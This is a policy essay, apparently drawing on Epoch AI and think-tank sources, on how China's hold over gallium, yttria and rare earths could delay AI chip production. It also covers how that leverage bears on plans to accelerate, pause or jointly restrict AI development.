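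These limits change how a material shortage would affect each kind of plant. AI chip designers can usually outbid makers of phones and laptops, so they can absorb a fall in output as long as other customers still have supply to give up. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest American designers.

| Production step | Share of output the four designers used | Fall in output they could absorb by outbidding others |
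|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers, 2024 and 2025 | about 11% | up to 89% |
| Advanced packaging at TSMC, 2025 | 80 to 85% | 15 to 20% |
| High-bandwidth memory, second half of 2025 | nearly all | almost none |

The logic figure has probably shrunk since then, because Rubin uses the same 3-nanometre process as many other products, but the contrast with memory remains. A yttria shortage that cut logic output by 10 percent would hurt phone makers first, while the same cut at a memory plant would reduce the supply of AI accelerators almost immediately. A supplier could therefore slow AI compute more by withholding etching-chamber parts from memory plants than by withholding gallium from makers of power converters.

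Accelerator designers can soften a memory shortage by putting less memory on each accelerator. SK Hynix said some customers were choosing stacks of eight memory chips over stacks of twelve to build more accelerators from a limited supply. Eight-chip stacks need a third fewer memory chips, so designers who had not already switched could lose a third of their supply and still build the same number of accelerators. Those accelerators would hold less data, which would slow some of the largest models.

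### Whether a supplier can aim at one country

The delays described so far apply to the whole world. A government that wants to slow a rival needs a shortage that hurts the rival more than it hurts other countries, including its own.

Restricting materials is a poor way to target one country's AI compute because materials enter production far from the final buyer. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips. Its plants serve customers from many countries, as do South Korea's memory plants. The same etching chamber can process wafers for Nvidia, Apple and a Chinese phone company, so a government cannot use export licences for yttria to single out the American orders.

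Chinese officials could instead demand that TSMC stop serving American customers in exchange for materials. Nvidia and Apple take up most of TSMC's advanced capacity, so the company would lose much of its business by agreeing. It would more likely use its stockpiles, buy through other countries and ask the American and Taiwanese governments for help. Chinese officials could also refuse licences only for chip plants in the United States, but those plants make a small share of the world's AI chips. Parts that go straight into American data centres, such as fibre or power converters, would be easier to target, but they generally have substitutes, and much of the trade in them passes through third countries.

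A general shortage would still affect countries unevenly because they receive different shares of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. If that pattern continued, a halt at TSMC and the Korean memory makers would make the United States lose more than seven times as much new compute as China. Chinese plants would still have their own supply of materials and would keep making accelerators.

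Despite this advantage, a halt would also harm China. Its phone, computer and car makers buy large numbers of chips from Taiwan and South Korea, and its AI companies would lose the Nvidia chips that the United States now allows them to buy. Domestic production could replace only part of that loss. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. A halt would narrow the gap between the American and Chinese stocks of compute, but Chinese developers would still have much less.

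### Delays compared with AI forecasts

If AI progress depended on compute alone, a delay in compute would delay AI timelines by the same amount. Algorithms also improve, so the delays above are closer to upper limits. Even a six-month halt at every AI chip plant in the world, a far larger disruption than any since China's controls began in 2023, would therefore delay AI timelines by between a few weeks and six months.

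Forecasts of AI timelines differ by much more than that. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A similar survey one year before had put the 50 percent date at 2060. The wording of the question mattered even more. When the researchers were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116. AI has advanced quickly since then and many people now expect earlier dates, but forecasters in late 2026 still disagree by a decade or more.

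Under the harsher formula, D = c × h, an embargo would have to stop all AI chip production for five years, or halve it for ten, to delay AI compute by five years. The new gallium plants in Australia and Greece should be running well before then, and chipmakers would have time to approve other materials for their tools.

Even a short delay could matter when competitors are only months apart. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A six-month delay that affected only the companies behind the closed models could erase most of a lead like that, if the lead depended on the compute they lost.

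## What follows for plans to speed up or slow down AI

A government that wants to change how soon AI reaches a given ability has four broad options. It can build AI compute as fast as possible on its own, limit its AI development unilaterally, try to slow a rival, or agree with other governments to slow down together. China's hold on refined materials could affect all four, but only while it lasts.

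### How long China's hold will last

In *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon*, a paper for the European Union Institute for Security Studies, Teer (2026) expects China's leverage over critical materials to last. American, Japanese and European efforts are not on track to replace either the volume or the range of China's production within the next decade. China mines or refines at least 70 percent of the world's supply of 17 of the 34 materials that the EU considers critical, so if a new plant elsewhere supplies one of them, Beijing can still restrict many others. Teer also thinks Beijing has avoided provoking its customers too far. In the second half of 2025, it let exports of most materials partly recover, to a controlled level. A complete stop would have made buyers search much harder for other suppliers, and the low volumes also make it hard for them to build stockpiles.

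*From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on US dependence on Chinese rare earths, estimates that most new projects outside China will not reach full scale before about 2035. Akimitsu's figures also support the view that China's hold on supply will last. Since 2020 the concentration index has risen from 9,401 to 9,804 for gallium production and from 3,768 to 5,054 for rare-earth mining. Only graphite mining became slightly less concentrated.

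In February 2025, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment called China's edge "potent—but potentially eroding". Each restriction gives other countries a reason to accept the short-term cost of new suppliers. To keep its edge, China has to choose materials it can restrict without hurting its own producers much or letting the affected countries diversify quickly together. *Xi-Trump Pause on Rare-Earths Tariff Shields AI Bubble Temporarily*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites estimates that the United States needs four to ten years to build rare-earth processing on a meaningful scale. It argues that China's monopoly will eventually lose its power because other countries can learn the technology.

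Beijing seems to share that worry. China Money Network's *China Tightens Control Over Rare Earth Industry, US Envoy Warns* (2026) reports that the US ambassador, David Perdue, said China had moved from controlling exports to penalising firms that look for other suppliers. Perdue has an obvious interest in saying so, but China's commerce ministry does offer rewards for verified reports of violations involving strategic minerals, and new rules let the authorities stop people who break export-control or technology rules from leaving the country. China would have less reason to guard its know-how so closely if it thought its lead was permanent.

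Teer and the Carnegie analysts disagree less than they seem to, because how long dependence on China lasts varies by buyer. Car makers need thousands of tonnes of magnets and could remain dependent well past 2035. AI hardware needs so little gallium that one or two new plants would be enough. Yttrium and dysprosium are harder to source elsewhere, since refiners outside China have only begun to produce heavy rare earths.

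Mutual dependence may matter more than either side's market share. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, so neither could do the other much harm by ending trade. The Carnegie analysts describe the present US-China relationship as "mutually assured disruption", after the nuclear doctrine. In November 2026, China extended its pause on gallium and germanium curbs eight days after the United States filed its new chip rule. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the pause expire. The extension is some evidence that mutual dependence steadies both governments. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch".

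Other motives could explain the same restraint. Xi wants calm relations before a party congress in 2027, and President Trump had just lobbied successfully for Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who favours chip sales to China. A few weeks of restraint are weak evidence that dependence will prevent conflict when the stakes are higher.

*Demystifying China's critical minerals strategies* disputes the idea that China's mineral policies are a weapon. It argues that they have mainly served domestic aims, and that treating China as the risk could itself lead to disruptive policies. This fits the export quotas before 2010 fairly well, but it is hard to reconcile with controls that China announced one to three days after American or Dutch chip measures. China could have built the industry for domestic reasons and later used it as leverage abroad.

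### Why the AI forecast matters

Leverage over materials lasts only until buyers have alternatives, so its effect on AI depends on what AI can do by then. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reports that many leaders of the top laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power. If they are right, superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive within three to five years, when China's hold on materials would still be largely intact. But if AI reaches that level around 2047, the median date in the late-2023 researcher survey, the plants that Australia, Greece and others are planning will have been running for well over a decade.

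The date also affects whether a government should use its leverage now or save it. Suppose that leverage halves every five years if left alone, and that using it now doubles the rate of decline because buyers hurry to build plants. If a share x of today's leverage would remain at the decisive moment without early use, x² would remain with early use, a reduction of x − x².

| Years until the decisive moment | Leverage left if saved | Leverage left if used now | Cost of early use |
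|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 76% | 11 points |
| 3 | 66% | 44% | 22 points |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 10 | 25% | 6% | 19 points |
| 20 | 6% | 0.4% | 6 points |

Early use loses the most leverage when the decisive moment is about five years away. If it is a year away, buyers don't have time to build much, and if it is 20 years away, the leverage will be nearly gone anyway. The rates of decline used here are only illustrative, and gallium has shown no such decline so far. But if early use doubles the speed of any steady decline, the loss is always greatest when half the leverage would otherwise remain.

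Chips raise the same problem for the United States. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman examined it in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay. They asked whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the strongest models. The combinations of answers make eight "worlds", each calling for a different policy.

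If superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten chip controls "to the limits of enforceability". If copying is easy because China has its own supply of good chips, the controls would be essentially useless. If it is easy because of theft or leaked methods, the controls would still cause some delay. If AI levels off and copying is easy, the controls might even backfire by hindering the spread of American systems abroad.

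Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepted that framework but reached the opposite policy conclusion. It argued that progress from larger models had stalled, so strict controls would cost American firms the Chinese market without securing a decisive lead. Rapid AI progress during the rest of 2026, especially in mathematics, has weakened that premise. The commentary's other argument, that the controls were less effective than their supporters hoped, has held up better. It cited as a sign of this Zhipu's GLM-5, a Chinese model that relied entirely on Chinese chips.

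A government that expects superintelligence soon should therefore be willing to accept a mineral shortage to keep its chip controls, because the shortage costs money while access to chips may determine which country leads in AI. One that expects slow progress has more reason to trade chips for minerals. But Beijing can reason the same way. If Chinese leaders also expected superintelligence soon, they would be more willing to restrict mineral exports, so the forecast that strengthens the case for chip controls would also make a shortage more likely.

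### Accelerating alone

China would have a veto over another country's AI acceleration if it could stop the building of AI compute no matter what that country offered. If money or concessions can restore the supply of materials, China has only bargaining power.

Most of the evidence suggests that shortages of these materials would make AI hardware more expensive but would not stop its production. Even at autumn 2026 prices, gallium adds almost nothing to the cost of a data centre, and no known shortage of the four materials has stopped an AI chip plant. A government that wanted to speed up AI could also pay chipmakers' suppliers to stockpile several years' worth of yttria and finished chamber parts.

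But Chinese officials can refuse a licence to a named buyer at any price. The May 2026 summit also suggests that money alone was not enough, since Washington had to negotiate for yttrium and indium that American companies were willing to buy. A government can still offer policy concessions. Lowering tariffs would hardly affect American AI plans, but giving China access to more chips could harm them more than a shortage would. If a concession doubled China's share of new compute from about 10 to 20 percent at American expense, the American share would fall from roughly seven times China's to three times.

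The threat may also work by discouraging new chip controls in the first place. In *The Tech High Ground*, a later *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan (2026) warns that as fear of retaliation grows, the United States will find it harder to protect itself against coercion. The November 2026 chip rule is a useful test because it targeted something China valued. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggling. Washington targeted both during a truce, and Beijing did not retaliate by restricting minerals in the first weeks. At least in this case, then, China could not block US chip policy either.

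Sullivan recommends diversifying supply without trying to become self-sufficient. Sullivan accepts that complete resilience is probably out of reach, but argues that each dependence removed leaves a rival with fewer "high cards". Priority should go to inputs whose loss would do broad, immediate harm and take a long time to repair. For AI hardware, this makes yttria and chamber parts much higher priorities than battery graphite.

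Teer names a conflict over Taiwan, or the approach to one, as a conceivable trigger for China cutting off critical materials completely. Concessions would then be unlikely to reopen trade. But a conflict would probably also stop the Taiwanese plants that make almost all AI chips, so losing the materials would add little to the damage in the first months.

### Slowing down alone

A country might limit its own AI development because it thinks the technology is unsafe or wants time to prepare for its effects. The usual objection is that others will overtake it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a US pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence,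 so they had no reason to understate the value of a pause.

Could chip controls stretch those six months? Let L be the leader's advantage in months and r the rival's speed as a fraction of its normal pace. The leader can then pause for

P = L ÷ r

before the rival draws level. Now suppose that the controls work perfectly and the rival gets no new chips from anyone, including its own factories. It can still improve its algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If chips alone grow 2.5-fold a year, the two together grow 7.5-fold, and the rival without new chips keeps

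r = ln 3 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 0.55

of its speed. A lead of six months would then last about 11. The rival might be slower than that, because testing new algorithms takes chips, but real controls also leak and China makes its own accelerators. Chip leverage can therefore lengthen a unilateral pause by months. It cannot support one that lasts many years.

A country can slow down more safely if its rival isn't trying to overtake it. Sullivan and Feldman think that if superintelligence is achievable but hard to copy and China is not racing, the United States "could more comfortably exercise unilateral restraint". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is far from clear that the two countries are racing now. It finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. But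 it also warns that talk of a race could push China into one. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, and they acknowledge that it could race in secret before then. A country that slows down because it believes its rival isn't racing therefore needs good intelligence about that rival more than it needs critical materials such as gallium.

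A slowdown can also use up leverage. If American laboratories had to stop expanding, TSMC and the memory makers would have spare capacity, and chip designers would press for permission to sell more chips abroad. Without export controls, a domestic limit would partly move AI compute to other countries. Keeping the controls would risk retaliation, but a slowing country would be less exposed to it than an accelerating one, because it would be building fewer data centres and so would need fewer lasers and spare parts. Its car makers and armed forces would remain as exposed as before.

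Policy experts disagree about whether using chip controls early weakens them later. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain. Chinese developers adapted with hardware that met the export rules and with models and software that needed less compute. Sullivan replies to critics that the controls did not create China's push for domestic chips, because its leaders had already made it a top priority. If Sullivan is right, the United States gave up little by acting early, and a government that may later want to pause AI development has good reason to keep the controls in place until then.

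China could not use materials to protect a slowdown of its own in the same way. It is behind in compute, so it would have to hold back countries that are already ahead, and new refineries would probably open before an embargo had delayed those countries by several years.

### Withholding materials to slow a rival

A refining country may find this plan attractive because it would lose little by withholding some materials, such as gallium. But a ban on magnet exports would idle many of China's own factories.

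Teer describes how Beijing also uses the details in licence applications to map foreign industries. Officials could use this knowledge to find a single small supplier, such as the main maker of one chamber coating, and refuse it a licence. That would be the most dangerous form of the plan, because the rest of the industry might not notice until its spare parts ran out.

A broader cut could take the form of the measured reductions that Teer describes. These avoid provoking a rush to build refineries, but they are too small to slow AI because chipmakers would outbid other users for whatever remained on sale. A cut deep enough to keep chipmakers from getting supplies would have to be close to a complete stop, which Beijing has reason to avoid.

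Banning exports to only one country does not solve this, because other countries can pass the materials on. Teer suggests that Beijing reduced supplies to almost everyone in 2025 because a ban on the United States alone would have let American defence firms get materials this way. AI hardware needs even smaller quantities, so supplying it through a third country would be even easier. A broad ban, however, gives many governments the same grievance and the same reason to pay for new plants.

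Retaliation could also hurt the refining country more than lost sales would. When China was slow to issue rare-earth licences in 2025, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to it. Teer wants Europe to prepare a stronger threat, using controls on semiconductor technology to force a quick settlement. Chinese chip plants use many Dutch, Japanese and American machines that need spare parts and servicing. A ban on both would gradually reduce the plants' output, much as a shortage of yttria linings would elsewhere. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China also gets more than 90 percent of its advanced chips from Taiwan, where a materials embargo would do much of its damage.

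Some of these drawbacks matter less if the embargo comes at the decisive moment. A government that believed its rival was a few months from superintelligence might accept years of retaliation and lost customers in exchange for a short delay. But the rival could keep working for much of those few months with stockpiled materials and chips already in use, so the government would have to act well before it could be sure the moment had come.

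### Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Any of these plans would depend on countries other than the leading builder of AI and the leading refiner. The Carnegie analysts expect the success of both American and Chinese controls to depend on how far these other countries comply. These countries' interests differ from Washington's and from one another's.

Taiwan loses in almost every version of a materials war, since an embargo aimed at American AI would hit its factories first. It also has reason to be wary of friendly countries' remedies, because moving advanced production to the United States would reduce the world's need for Taiwanese chips, which many Taiwanese see as part of the island's protection. Larger stocks of finished parts on the island and suppliers outside China would help Taiwan without that risk.

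South Korea's memory makers sell to both the United States and China and have more orders than they can fill, which gives Seoul unusual bargaining power with both governments. Beijing has treated South Korea relatively well, sending it nearly all the dysprosium oxide that China exported after August 2025. Seoul could lose that treatment if it openly joins a new round of chip restrictions. South Korea's memory plants are also where a yttria shortage would cut AI compute soonest.

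China halted exports of several materials to Japan in early 2026 after Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, so Japan now has less to lose by siding with Washington and more to gain from shared reserves. Japan also makes many of the world's ceramic chamber parts. An allied plan to protect American chip plants would therefore fail if it left Japanese powder suppliers short of materials.

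Teer recommends semiconductor technology as Europe's counter-threat, which largely means asking one Dutch company, ASML, to risk its Chinese sales on behalf of carmakers across the EU. The Dutch government would reasonably want compensation, or at least a promise of shared materials. Teer notes that American and Japanese stockpiles mostly serve those countries' own companies, so a shortage could set allied industries against each other.

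Together these four countries have more control over new AI compute than China does, because a refusal by TSMC, ASML or the Korean memory makers would be much harder to get around than a refusal by a gallium refinery. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that the chip-producing states have joined American export controls so far because they share American concern about Chinese capabilities and value their alliance with the United States. The paper argues that they might also join a wider agreement because an unsafe AI system trained elsewhere could harm them too. They would have little interest in exporting advanced chips to a "compute haven" that undercut their own safety rules.

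### Slowing down together

Scher and colleagues have written one of the most detailed drafts of such an agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and approves and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several models from 2025 already exceed the upper limit. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips, inspectors would check how their owners use them, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory onward. The coalition would also restrict research that makes AI more capable with less computation.

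For countries outside the coalition, the draft relies first on export controls on chips and "chip manufacturing inputs", which could include materials. Controlling materials has some appeal because a coalition that included China could close a gap in today's controls. A country that wanted to build a secret chip industry could not turn to Chinese refiners for magnets, yttria or furnace graphite if those refiners were subject to the same controls.

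Counting materials would be a poor way to check compliance, however. If each H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, and power converters need 130 kilograms of gallium per gigawatt, then the largest unmonitored cluster, with 16 chips, would need about three grams of gallium. Inspectors would have to notice that amount missing from a world output of some 900 tonnes.

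| | AI chips | Gallium |
|---|---|---|
| Main producers | One company in Taiwan makes almost all | 16 plants in China make nearly all |
| Form | Separate processors, about $31,000 each | Metal that anyone can melt, divide and blend |
| Other uses | Few outside large data centres | Phones, radar, LEDs and solar cells |
| Needed for 100,000 H100s | $3.1 billion of chips, drawing 140 megawatts | About 18 kilograms, costing $38,000 |

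Inspectors can also use chips to estimate how much computation their owner can do, whereas a kilogram of gallium could end up in power converters for a huge data centre or in several thousand phones. Large clusters need buildings, cooling and power lines that are hard to hide, while eighteen kilograms of gallium fits in a suitcase. Cutting the total supply wouldn't help much either, since the converters need such a small share of world output.

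This is why advanced chips are often compared to nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares them to the equipment and material used to enrich uranium, because both are rare and costly. It also acknowledges that restrictions give countries that cannot buy chips a reason to smuggle them, find methods that need fewer of them, or build their own supply chains. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might also resent the restrictions.

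Other proposals put less trust in agreements. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews an argument that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made in 2025. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival approaches superintelligence alone, and therefore to stop it by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or strikes on their power supply. Their supply-chain plans mainly concern keeping chips away from malicious actors and expanding American chip production to reduce the risk from a conflict over Taiwan. Materials play little part in the threat itself because sabotage could disable existing data centres within days, whereas an embargo would take months to affect new ones. But new American chip plants would still need yttria and other materials, so they would remove only part of the exposure to China.

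Sullivan and Feldman consider a mutual slowdown plausible but fragile, because each side would distrust the other, struggle to verify its compliance and gain a great deal by breaking the agreement first. They think a deal would be more viable if breakthroughs were easy to copy, since both countries would then fear what others might do with them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that both powers have a vital interest in avoiding a race. That interest gives them a motive to agree, but no way to know whether the other has complied.

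Cutting off materials could still serve as a penalty for cheating. One of the two leading members could threaten to stop exporting chips and chipmaking tools, and the other could threaten to stop exporting refined materials such as gallium and yttrium. The threat would be serious for both economies, but an embargo would be slow to affect AI, because a member that broke the agreement could keep using the chips it already had.

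Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version that deals with this problem. If the coalition dismantled existing AI chips and the plants that make them, a country that wanted to restart might need a decade or more to rebuild. It would have to buy lithography magnets, chamber linings and furnace parts in bulk, and refusing to supply them could add years to the rebuilding. The published draft leaves the chips in place, partly because the group thought governments were more likely to accept that.
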